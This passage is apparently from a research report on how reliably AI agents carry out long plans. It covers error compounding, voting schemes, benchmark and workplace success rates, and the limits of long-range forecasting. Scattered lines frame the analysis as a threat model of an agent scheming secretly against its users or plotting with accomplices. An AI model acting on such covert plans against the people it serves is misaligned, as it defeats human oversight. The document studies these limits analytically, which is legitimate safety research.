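Sinha and colleagues also designed a test in which a model could fail only at carrying out a plan, because they supplied both the plan and the knowledge it required. They gave the model a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers marked a turn as correct if the model changed its previous total by the right amount, so one wrong total did not automatically make later turns wrong.

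The main experiment tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without reasoning first. All but the smallest in each family were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best model's chance of a flawless run fell below 50% within 15 turns. Accuracy on individual turns also declined as the task went on, so the hazard rate rose.

Accuracy might have fallen because a long history is confusing or because the history contained the model's own errors. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the history with a chosen share of wrong answers and measured accuracy at turn 100. Models were less accurate than at the start even when the history had no errors, so length did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free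 history, but they also got worse when the history contained errors.

Sinha and colleagues call this "self-conditioning". A language model learns to produce likely continuations of a text, and a text with many wrong sums is likely to continue with another. The models became less reliable as they repeated the task, unlike people, who usually improve with practice.

Earlier errors no longer lowered accuracy when models reasoned before each answer. Qwen3 models in reasoning mode were about as accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for success rather than a likely continuation. Or they may have worked on each turn afresh, since their written reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers.

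Telling the models to check their work helped much less. Gemma3 models improved at first, but the checks filled their context window and the models' accuracy later collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking. Deleting older turns from the history helped more, but this works only when the agent no longer needs them.

Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in a single turn. Even very large models could not reliably add more than about six numbers without it. GPT-5 with reasoning could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro could add 120.

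An agent with access to tools would write a short program to do the adding, so we can't infer much from these numbers about how long a real project an agent can complete. To see whether self-conditioning occurs in more realistic work, Sinha and colleagues read notes on failed runs from three other tests. They judged that something similar had happened in about 20% of failures on general research questions, 33% in online shopping and 48% in simulated household chores. These estimates are rough because it is often unclear which step in a run was wrong.

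### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) divided a long task so finely that no copy of the model had to do more than one step, rather than building a model that could handle the whole task. Their system, MAKER, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Twenty disks require at least 2^20 − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. In earlier tests, leading models that tried to write out the whole solution mostly failed beyond five or six disks.

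MAKER makes a fresh call to the model for every move, giving it the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the new position. Because it does not see the rest of the history, old errors cannot influence it in the way Sinha and colleagues found, but a single wrong move would still ruin the solution.

For each move, the software therefore keeps asking the model until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability p, and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability

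p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

We can see why by swapping the right and wrong votes in any series that ends with the right answer k votes ahead. The wrong answer then wins by k. The original series has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p / (1 − p))^k times as likely as the swapped one.

If p is 99.9%, requiring a lead of one vote, which is the same as not voting, gives almost no chance of completing all the moves. Requiring a lead of two gives a 35% chance, and a lead of three gives 99.9%.

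MAKER used a lead of three votes and GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without a special reasoning mode, and made every move correctly. The software also threw away badly formatted replies and any that reached 750 tokens. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, compared with about one in a thousand for shorter ones. Throwing replies away helped mainly by removing errors likely to recur in several votes on the same move. Even so, one move took 18 rounds of voting.

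The whole run needed more than three million replies from the model. The lead in votes that an answer needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, s, so the total cost grows in proportion to s × ln(s). With a model that is right 99% of the time, a 90% chance of success requires a lead of two votes for a thousand steps and four votes for a million. The longer task costs about two thousand times as much, although it has only a thousand times as many steps. If each call covers several steps, the cost rises exponentially with the number of steps per call, because the replies rarely agree on a whole sequence.

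This works only if the task divides into small steps, the right answer to each step is more likely than any wrong one, and the software can tell when two answers agree. The Tower of Hanoi is an ideal case, and Meyerson and colleagues also supplied the strategy. The puzzle changed only when MAKER made a move. They could measure p by checking a sample of the model's moves against the known solution, then choose k before starting.

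Many steps in a real plan do not meet these conditions. A plotter could ask a thousand copies of a model how best to approach a possible accomplice, but could have the first conversation only once. Taking a vote among the copies would also help little if they all misjudged the accomplice in the same way.

### Steps that a model keeps getting wrong

Voting can fail even on a puzzle when the votes share the same errors. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested one-step calls with voting on Checkers Jumping, in which n red and n blue pieces on a line swap sides by sliding and jumping. The solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or only 195 with 13 pieces a side. OpenAI's o4-mini never completed that version, even when a move had to lead by three votes to be chosen.

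The model made almost no errors on most moves, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time. Typically, the error was that it chose the right move but left out a piece when writing down a long row of identical ones. Voting makes errors on these few moves more likely. If the model is right 40% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes lowers its accuracy to 23%, and a larger lead lowers it further. Each call receives only the current position, so later calls cannot detect that a piece is missing.

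Pushkin and Abbé's method, LEAD, first collects several answers for the next move and accepts the answer if they all agree. If they disagree, it asks the model to predict the next eight moves, starting both from the current position and from the one before. It discards predictions that contradict the move already made and takes a vote among the rest. Looking ahead can reveal an inconsistency, and a move that the model gets wrong from one starting point may be easy from another. These are the results for GPT-5.2:

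| Pieces a side | Moves | One-step calls with voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 224 | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 80% |

With voting alone, GPT-5.2 always failed the 255-move puzzle but nearly always solved the 288-move one, so length cannot explain the failures. The model failed when the solution included a move that it consistently got wrong. This may also help explain why METR's repeated runs of the same task so often end the same way.

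LEAD raised o4-mini's success with 13 pieces from 0% to 76%, but used about 7 million tokens per solution instead of 1.5 million. It also fails when every answer contains the same mistake, because it then accepts the answer without looking ahead. With 17 pieces, GPT-5.2 gave the same wrong answer so often that Pushkin and Abbé had to compare 70 answers per move. Different models tended to make mistakes on different moves, which suggests that a mixed group of models would be more reliable than many copies of one.

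### Websites, databases and robots

The puzzles isolate particular kinds of error, but agents usually work with tools whose output they cannot fully predict. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3,100 runs in which agents used websites, operating systems and databases or controlled a simulated robot. They lengthened short tasks by adding steps, such as permission checks, or by joining several tasks together. They tested GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 in all four settings.

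As tasks got longer, success generally held steady or declined slowly at first, then dropped abruptly. On websites, the drop came after only a small extension. Agents working with operating systems and databases handled longer extensions before success dropped, while robot tasks became much harder with even the smallest extension. The number of steps at which agents fail therefore varies with the type of task.

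If the hazard were constant, success would fall fastest at the beginning. The slow decline followed by a sudden drop suggests instead that each added piece of work was riskier than the last, whereas METR's results suggest a hazard that falls with length. The difference may come from the choice of tasks. METR compares different tasks of different lengths, and some of its long ones happen to suit agents. Wang, Bai and colleagues extended the same tasks, which is a better way to study length. But joining tasks together also makes planning harder, so their experiment does not completely separate length from difficulty.

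The two models' scores also converged after they dropped on websites, operating systems and databases. This weakly supports Barak and Edelman's view that better planners lose their advantage over long horizons, because two models that almost always fail will have similar scores anyway.

An AI judge classified the causes of failure, and its labels agreed closely with a person's on a sample of 40 runs. Poor planning, forgotten instructions and lost information were all major causes. In one example, a database agent forgets to exclude deleted records from an early table. All its later calculations use that table, so they are all wrong. No error message appears, so the agent has no reason to look back, which makes the mistake much harder to repair than a crash.

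### Runs that go well or go badly wrong

After reviewing 1,547 papers on long tasks, Chen and colleagues concluded that independent compounding is "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law." A null model is a simple assumption that researchers compare with their data. The survey describes departures from this model in both timing and outcome. Coding agents, for example, show measurable signs of trouble before they fail. In an analysis of 16,758 coding runs, capable agents often found the right part of the program but failed later, so the risk was not evenly spread over the run.

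Vending-Bench, a test in which agents manage a simulated vending-machine business, gives the clearest example of uneven outcomes. Some runs last for more than 20 million tokens. The better models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that fell into a "meltdown", from which it rarely recovered. The meltdowns showed no clear link to how full the model's context window was. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that long runs tend to end either well or disastrously, and that researchers cannot yet reliably predict the trigger. They found no general theory that explains all these results.

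The newest model in the puzzle experiments, GPT-5.2, is well behind the best models of late 2026, so today's agents may derail less often. The best public models complete 27-hour tasks about half the time. If such a task took 1,000 actions and every mistake were fatal, an agent could succeed that often only if it made about one mistake in 1,400 actions. It seems more likely that agents make more mistakes than this and repair many of them, especially in software.

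If most failures come from a few runs that go badly wrong, a planner can gain a lot by stopping those runs early. A programmer who notices that an agent keeps repeating the same steps without progress can restore yesterday's copy of the code and start again, losing a day's work. Starting again is much harder once the agent has sent messages, spent money or alarmed an opponent.

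## How much success is lost in messy working conditions?

Researchers can separate the effect of noise from that of length by giving an agent the same task under normal and altered conditions. The task's length stays the same, so any loss of success comes from the alteration. In one large experiment using this method, agents coped well with broken tools but less well with reworded instructions. In real jobs, agents succeed much less often than on benchmarks, and the reasons are harder to separate.

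### Broken tools and reworded instructions

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models as agents on two benchmarks. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released the models between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA tests general assistants on tasks that involve browsing websites, handling files and combining several tools, and the team used 165 of these tasks. In the airline tasks of τ-bench, the agent works in customer service, where it talks to simulated customers, changes bookings and issues refunds. The team used 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

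Borrowing from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people, Rabanser and colleagues divided reliability into four dimensions.

| Dimension | Question | How they measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent do the same thing every time? | Five runs of each task |
| Robustness | Does it still succeed when conditions change? | Success under changed conditions, divided by normal success |
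| Predictability | Can it tell when it is likely to fail? | Its stated confidence, compared with its results |
| Safety | How much harm do its failures cause? | How often it broke rules, and how serious the breaches were |

The robustness tests involved three changes. Tools had a 20% chance of failing, for example by timing out or refusing a login. The format of the tools also changed, with fields renamed or dates written differently. Finally, each task was reworded in five ways that kept its meaning, such as "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". An agent that completes 60% of tasks normally and 54% with faulty tools has a robustness score of 0.9.

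Most models scored close to the maximum of 1 with faulty tools and with altered formats. Rewording lowered many models' scores more, and the newest models were only modestly better. The team found this counterintuitive, since a failing tool seems more serious than a paraphrase.

Feedback may explain the difference. When a tool times out, the agent can see the failure and try again. If a task needs ten calls to a tool and each has a 20% chance of failing, an agent that never retries completes all ten only 11% of the time. One retry per call raises this to 66%, and two raise it to 92%. But if an agent misunderstands its instructions, no error message appears, and it may carry on with the wrong task. A tool that returned believable but false information should be dangerous for the same reason.

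GAIA's tasks range from simple lookups to complicated work with many tools. The agents didn't consistently lose a larger share of their success on the harder tasks, even though these tend to need more actions and so give more opportunities for a fault. Larger models were generally more robust. Both results fit Soares's view that capable agents get past obstacles. However, the disturbances were mild, such as a renamed field, and the experiment left out deliberate attacks. Barak and Edelman's argument is about markets and political rivals, which are much harder to deal with.

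### Succeeding every time

Agents in the same study often failed at tasks they had shown they could do, even when nothing had changed. The gap between pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs at a task succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed, measures this inconsistency. If an agent has an 80% chance on every task and its runs are independent, its pass@5 is 99.97% but its pass^5 is only 33%. If it instead always succeeds at 80% of the tasks and always fails at the rest, both are 80%. Pass@k matters when one success is enough, as for a burglar who can try many doors, and pass^k matters when every attempt must succeed, as for one who has to get past the same guard every night.

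Rabanser and colleagues found a clear gap between the two. They also gave each task a consistency score of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded, and averaged the scores. A task scores 1 if all its runs end the same way and 0 if half of them succeed. All the models had low or modest average scores, and newer models did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can find more ways to approach a task.

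The team had turned off the deliberate randomness in each model's choice of words where the model allowed it. The remaining variation came from things like rounding in the calculations and how busy the servers were, so some of the noise that affects an agent's work comes from the computers that run it.

METR's repeated runs agree with one another much more often, probably because its tasks vary more in difficulty.

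The consistency score also depends partly on how many tasks an agent can do at all. If an agent improves from a 10% chance of success on every task to a 50% chance, its score drops from 0.64 to 0, even though the agent has become more useful. If it improves again to 100%, its score rises to 1. Low consistency may therefore be partly due to many of the tasks being at the edge of what current models can do.

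The study's overall reliability score, which combines consistency, robustness and predictability, rose only a little over 24 months, while accuracy rose considerably more. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Recent models broke fewer rules, although they still sometimes charged or refunded the wrong amount. They were also better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence was closer to how often they were right.

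A well-calibrated agent may still not know which steps of its plan to check. If it is 80% confident in every answer and right 80% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. To tell them apart, the agent needs to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Models generally improved at this on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest were worse than their predecessors. An agent would have particular trouble finding its own mistakes on a long task with little feedback.

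### Clean tests and messy jobs

METR doesn't expect agents to do as well in ordinary jobs as on its tests. It calls its tasks much "cleaner" than real work, because each one is self-contained, has clear instructions and ends in a result that a computer can score. Most jobs involve other people and produce results that are harder to judge.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025), a revised version of METR's original paper, lists 16 factors that make a task messy. They include whether a mistake is irreversible and whether the task uses up a limited resource. Agents did worse on messier tasks. This is weaker evidence about noise than the experiment with faulty tools, because it compares different tasks, and the messy ones may also be harder in other ways. But irreversible mistakes and limited resources are clearly relevant to long plans, because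 both leave fewer chances to retry.

Agents' results also depend on how their work is scored. In later work, METR found that agents performed substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. Code can pass every test and still be hard for colleagues to understand or maintain. The agents' environment was the same under both standards, so part of the apparent loss of success in real work may come from stricter scoring rather than from noise.

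Some work can't be tested automatically, and METR's November 2026 update included a few tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems. METR's staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR still rated newer models, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while it had rated models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar".

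That is fast progress, but nobody can yet calculate a reliable trend for such work. METR has few judgement tasks, and most of the human times in its new collection are estimates, as Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. Training may also help less here. Reinforcement learning works well in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answer at once, whereas it may take months to learn whether a new research direction is good. Barak and Edelman made a similar argument about delayed rewards.

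### Success rates inside OpenAI

AI companies can also see how often agents complete the work that employees give them. OpenAI published two reports on this in 2026 under the same main title. The first *Research acceleration* report (OpenAI, 2026) came out in September and the second *Research acceleration* report (OpenAI, 2026) in November. These are the November estimates of how often agents finished a task without human intervention, as given in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026):

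| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

For the September report, an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Leaving them out could bias the success rate in either direction. If 35 tasks in 100 clearly succeeded, 35 clearly failed and 30 were uncertain, the reported rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 35% to 65%. The human times are also estimates. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so those figures may not match the earlier ones.

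People also rescue many tasks. According to the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months needed at least one intervention. Supervised agents can therefore complete far more long tasks than the unaided figures suggest. An agent working secretly against its users couldn't ask them for this help.

The two October figures allow a rough comparison with METR's results. If the hazard rate were constant, an agent that completed 46% of tasks would complete about 21% of tasks twice as long, but OpenAI's agents completed 35%. Their odds of success fell by about 37% from the shorter tasks to the longer ones, compared with about 45% for each doubling of length in METR's original study. Extra length therefore seems to reduce agents' success no more at OpenAI than on METR's tests. The main difference is that OpenAI's agents start from a lower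 success rate. The best public models have an even chance of completing a 27-hour task in METR's new collection, according to Kinniment and colleagues, while OpenAI's agents failed more than half the time on tasks about a tenth as long.

However, researchers don't choose at random which tasks to delegate. OpenAI estimates that from August to mid-October, its agents succeeded without help 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. If a company gave its agents only these two kinds of work, and monitoring grew from 30% to 70% of the tasks, the overall success rate would rise from 41% to 63% without any improvement in the agents.

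OpenAI warned that changes in delegation could have affected its figures, and these changes may have pushed the success rate both up and down. In its September report, OpenAI described a notable increase in the use of agents to monitor runs, the easier of the two kinds of work, but also said that researchers had begun to delegate longer and higher-level tasks. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of people who use OpenAI's coding tool Codex, also found a shift to longer tasks. During the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who delegated at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. If researchers give better agents harder work, the measured success rate will rise more slowly than the agents' ability.

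OpenAI's staff find the agents valuable despite their failures. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's staff to keep the best agents for three months, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Researchers interviewed for the same report criticised the agents' judgement and complained about "AI slop", meaning large amounts of poor work. These views are compatible because a researcher can throw away the failures. Rabanser and colleagues similarly say that an agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when working on its own.

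### Naam's comparison

The writer and investor Ramez Naam thinks these figures undermine forecasts of very capable AI within a few years. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), he compares benchmark results with data from OpenAI and from the model card (a document describing a model) for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. His measure is the length of task an agent can complete 80% of the time. In the companies' own work, this is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google, according to Faisal.

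Naam converts each model's score on the ECI, an index that combines many benchmarks, into the time horizon METR would be expected to measure. These predicted horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The original *AI 2027* scenario implies horizons more than 110 times as long as either. Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted.

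Naam thinks this is because benchmarks need tasks whose results a computer can mark as right or wrong, which leaves out much of the mess of real work. He doesn't accuse the forecasters of bad faith, since they had no workplace data when they built their models. If he is right, an agent's benchmark horizon is a poor guide to how long a plan it could reliably carry out in the world.

His choice of 80% makes the gap look larger and progress look slower. We can see this by drawing a logistic curve through OpenAI's two figures for each month, treating the two groups of tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long:

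| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

The 50% horizon in October is about a twelfth of METR's 27 hours, a large gap but much smaller than 33-fold. This horizon doubled about every five months, not far from the 3.6 months METR reports. The 80% horizon hardly moved because the agents improved proportionally more on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve. METR has warned about the same effect in its own measurements. Two points are little evidence for a curve, and the 80% horizon here is far shorter than the tasks used to estimate it.

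A horizon of a few minutes is also hard to measure precisely. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks barely get harder as their length increases from 2 to 30 minutes. If the same is true of OpenAI's and Google's tasks, a small change in the success rate could move the 80% horizon across most of that range, and the difference between 9 and 16 minutes would mean very little.

Naam himself lists three objections. The first is that the ECI may not be the best measure. Converting a general index into a time horizon adds error, and a model can do unusually well or badly on METR's tasks given its overall score. But METR's direct measurements also show much longer horizons than OpenAI's workplace figures, so the index can't be the only cause of the gap.

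Another possibility is that Anthropic is far ahead of both companies. Naam complains that Anthropic has not published data as detailed as OpenAI's. Anthropic does report that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. According to The Rundown AI, "led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad request while people supervised it, and Claude itself gave some of the ratings. This figure measures how much work Anthropic delegates, and it can't be converted into a success rate to compare with OpenAI's.

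The third objection is that some tasks may be impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to fix a fault that lies in another team's system, or to reproduce a result that was a mistake. METR can remove such tasks from its tests, but a company's records will include them. They matter most when the required reliability is high. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and if more than 20% are impossible, no agent can reach 80% at any task length.

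By the same rough curve, if 15% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, the 80% horizon on the remaining tasks would be about half an hour instead of 16 minutes. If 30% were impossible, it would be nearly 80 minutes. Correcting for 15% would leave most of Naam's 33-fold gap, while correcting for 30% would reduce it to about sevenfold. The objection could therefore be important, but only if a surprisingly large share of the work is impossible.

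### Where the gap could come from

Differences in how OpenAI and METR measure human time could explain another large part of Naam's 33-fold gap. METR times people who are new to the code, and on its own software such people took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates describe researchers who know their projects well, a task that counts as 16 minutes at OpenAI might count as 80 minutes to nearly five hours at METR. The gap would then be only about twofold to sevenfold. ErnestScribbler estimates that ordinary errors in METR's times could explain a factor of only about 2.3.

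Even then, the agents' failures at OpenAI would still be real. An agent that doesn't know why a colleague wrote some code in a particular way is missing information, which is one kind of noise that threatens a plan. But a company can reduce this handicap by giving agents better records and access to past discussions, so not all of it is a permanent limit on how well AI can plan.

The kind of work probably also matters. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields but very different horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. OpenAI's rates of 79% and 25% show that results vary widely even within one company. An average over such different jobs poorly predicts whether an agent could carry out a particular plan.

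The workplace figures show that benchmark horizons are a poor estimate of what agents can currently do alone in an ordinary job, but not how much of the shortfall comes from noise. Researchers could find out by giving agents the same piece of work in two forms, once as a colleague actually requested it and once with complete instructions and all the relevant background. If they scored both by the same standard, the difference in success would measure the effect of the missing information. Repeating the comparison with short and long tasks would show whether that effect grows with length.

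## How far ahead can anyone predict, and how far does feedback replace prediction?

Complete instructions would remove one kind of noise from an agent's work, but nobody can tell the agent what will happen next year. Barak and Edelman's argument depends on how fast forecasts get worse as they reach further into the future, and on whether a more intelligent forecaster could predict much further ahead. The answers differ a good deal between the weather, national borders and nuclear programmes. A planner that can keep observing and adjusting needs much less foresight than one with a fixed plan.

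### Why better measurement adds so little

In a chaotic system, small errors in measuring the starting state grow exponentially. If errors double every two days, an error of size e grows to e × 2^(t/2) after t days. The forecast stays useful until the error reaches some limit L, which takes 2 × log₂(L/e) days. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more accurately adds 2 × log₂(1,000), or about 20 days, and adding another 20 days requires another thousandfold improvement.

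Other systems are harder to predict. Heninger (2023) calculated in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits one of the round disks on the table. An error the size of an atom becomes as large as a disk after 12 bounces. Measuring the ball's position a thousand times more precisely would extend the prediction by only about four bounces.

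In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz gave a reason why better instruments may not extend weather forecasts indefinitely, although the arithmetic above implies that they could. Small weather features change faster than large ones, so errors in them grow faster and then spread to larger features. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an error takes five days to spread from features 500 km across to features 1,000 km across, and half as long each time the sizes are halved. Removing the errors at one size after another then extends a five-day forecast by 2.5 days, then 1.25 days and so on, so the total never exceeds ten days, however fine the measurements.

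### How far ahead weather forecasts work

The usual figure for the atmosphere's limit is two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 study by Charney and colleagues, whose early computer model doubled its errors every five days. Lorenz's own model left out important atmospheric processes, and he later accepted that it illustrated the limit better than it measured it. More recent estimates are somewhat longer:

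| Basis of the estimate | Limit |
|---|---|
| Current forecasts, if their starting errors were a tenth as large | about 15 days in the mid-latitudes |
| Detailed simulations that start from almost identical states | 17 days in the mid-latitudes, over 20 in the tropics |
| Averages of many forecasts | about 23 days |
| An AI model whose starting conditions researchers corrected with hindsight | 27.5 days of practical skill |

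The last row is Vonich and Hakim's own experiment with GraphCast, an AI model that learned to forecast from decades of past weather. They adjusted the starting conditions of 732 forecasts for 2020 until each matched the weather that followed as closely as possible. This cut the error at ten days by 86%. In a smaller set of longer runs, the adjusted forecasts were about as accurate at 15 days as ordinary GraphCast forecasts at five. The 27.5-day figure is for large-scale pressure patterns, which GraphCast predicts best.

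A forecaster couldn't use this method in real time, because it requires knowing the outcome. Much of the original gain probably came from compensating for GraphCast's flaws, because the error fell by at most 21% when Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting conditions to a different AI model. The experiment still shows that the two-week limit is less firm than many meteorologists thought, but it gives no reason to expect daily forecasts a year ahead.

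### Forecasts of politics

Political forecasts also get worse the further ahead they look, but at very different rates. For his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected experts' forecasts of events one to five years ahead. Specialists struggled to beat experts from other fields, and they also struggled to beat simple extrapolation when they predicted changes of leader, policy or economic conditions. The book did not show that experts do no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, although it became famous as proof of that. It also contained no evidence about forecasts more than five years ahead.

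Tetlock had asked a few longer-range questions in 1988 and 1997, and by 2022 he could score them. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) reports how well people predicted which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change. The table gives their Brier scores, which are the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

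| Forecast | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: other forecasters | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The base-rate rows give every country the same probability, equal to the share of cases in which a change actually occurred. Nobody knew those shares in advance, so the base rate is hard to beat. At 25 years, the nuclear specialists' error was still half the base rate's. On borders, forecasters' error was about a third lower than the base rate's at ten years but only about an eighth lower at 25. Specialist knowledge didn't help on borders, however far ahead they forecast.

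Nuclear programmes may be easier to foresee because they take years and leave signs that specialists recognise. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea did so in 2006.

Only 15 nuclear specialists took part, and Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving questions to give forecasters a reasonable chance of being right. They thought it far-fetched that anyone could name the US president 25 years ahead. A long plan may well depend on similar questions, such as who will hold a particular office or which company will control a technology.

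Broader evidence is hard to find. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains that many old forecasts are too vague to score. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons*, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, covers predictions recorded with probabilities. According to lines fitted to the data, predictions made with 90% confidence came true about 83% of the time for events less than a year away and about 66% of the time for events more than five years away.

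### How AI forecasters do at longer range

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports that several AI systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, the best human forecasters. The comparison extrapolates from human forecasts made in 2024, so it is becoming less reliable. Professional forecasters still beat the bots in a Metaculus tournament that ran from January to April 2026. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, which predates the July results, objected that the questions resolved by then were mostly short-range and rich in data. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the contest, but its point about range is relevant to how far ahead anyone can predict.

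AI forecasts, like human ones, become less accurate as the lead time grows. *WorldReasoner* (2026) tested agents that could read only articles published before a chosen date. They were right about 62–65% of the time in the first third of the period before a question was settled, and 77–80% of the time one day before the end.

Such figures depend on both the forecaster's skill and the difficulty of the question, which usually falls as news comes in. Comparing forecasts with prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, helps separate the two. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) compared ten AI models' forecasts with the prices in 150 markets. Just after the markets opened, four models were more accurate than the market, and the best, Claude Opus 4.5, had an error 17% lower. Just before the markets closed, all ten were less accurate than the market, and Claude's error was 83% higher.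 *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found the same pattern in a larger set of events.

This doesn't establish that AI's advantage grows over longer horizons, because early prices often reflect only a few bets, and half of the markets in *TimeSeek* lasted less than about three months. The models seem to be good at combining information that is already public, while traders react faster to news.

Researchers can test long-range forecasts in a simulated world instead of waiting years for results. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) gave nine AI models reports on games of Freeciv, in which civilisations expand, trade and fight, and asked them about later turns. On yes-or-no questions, the average Brier score, where lower is better, rose from 0.205 at 30 turns ahead to 0.287 at 150, then fell slightly to 0.264 at 210. At the longer distances, the models would have done better by always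 answering 50%, which scores 0.25. Their error on quantities such as the number of cities grew almost fivefold between 30 and 210 turns.

One model also greatly underestimated the chance of bad outcomes. For each civilisation's treasury, it predicted an amount that the treasury had only a 10% chance of falling below. In the predictions that looked furthest ahead, about half of the treasuries ended up below that amount. A planner with this fault would think its reserves were safe when they weren't. The rival civilisations in the game followed fixed rules, so real opponents could be harder to predict.

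### Does chaos limit superhuman skill?

Heninger's pinball calculation was part of a project by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. The project examined what chaos means for very intelligent machines. The group's *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues that some predictions have a ceiling that no intelligence can exceed. A superhuman AI would have little advantage over people if they are already close to the ceiling on many skills, perhaps with help from narrow AI, but a serious advantage if they are far below it.

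A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the pinball essay objected that Heninger's proof was about a ball that nobody touches. An experienced player can trap the ball with the flippers and aim again, which removes most of the accumulated uncertainty. Heninger himself had noted that players improve by avoiding the chaotic parts of the game and developing skill where the ball is more predictable. We therefore can't infer much from the limit on prediction about how long a good player can keep the ball in play.

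### What feedback changes

Suppose a random shock pushes something off its target at every step and nothing corrects the error. The shocks are independent and follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of one unit, so most are smaller than one unit but a few are two or three. The shocks partly cancel, and their variances add, so after n steps the total error has a variance of n and a typical size of √n. The typical error is 10 units after 100 steps and 100 units after 10,000.

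Now suppose the planner removes half of the existing deviation at each step, just before the next shock. Halving a deviation divides its variance by four, so the variance V settles where

V = V/4 + 1

which gives V = 4/3 and a typical error of about 1.15. It stays at that level after 100 steps or 10,000. The planner never predicts a shock and only has to see where things are now.

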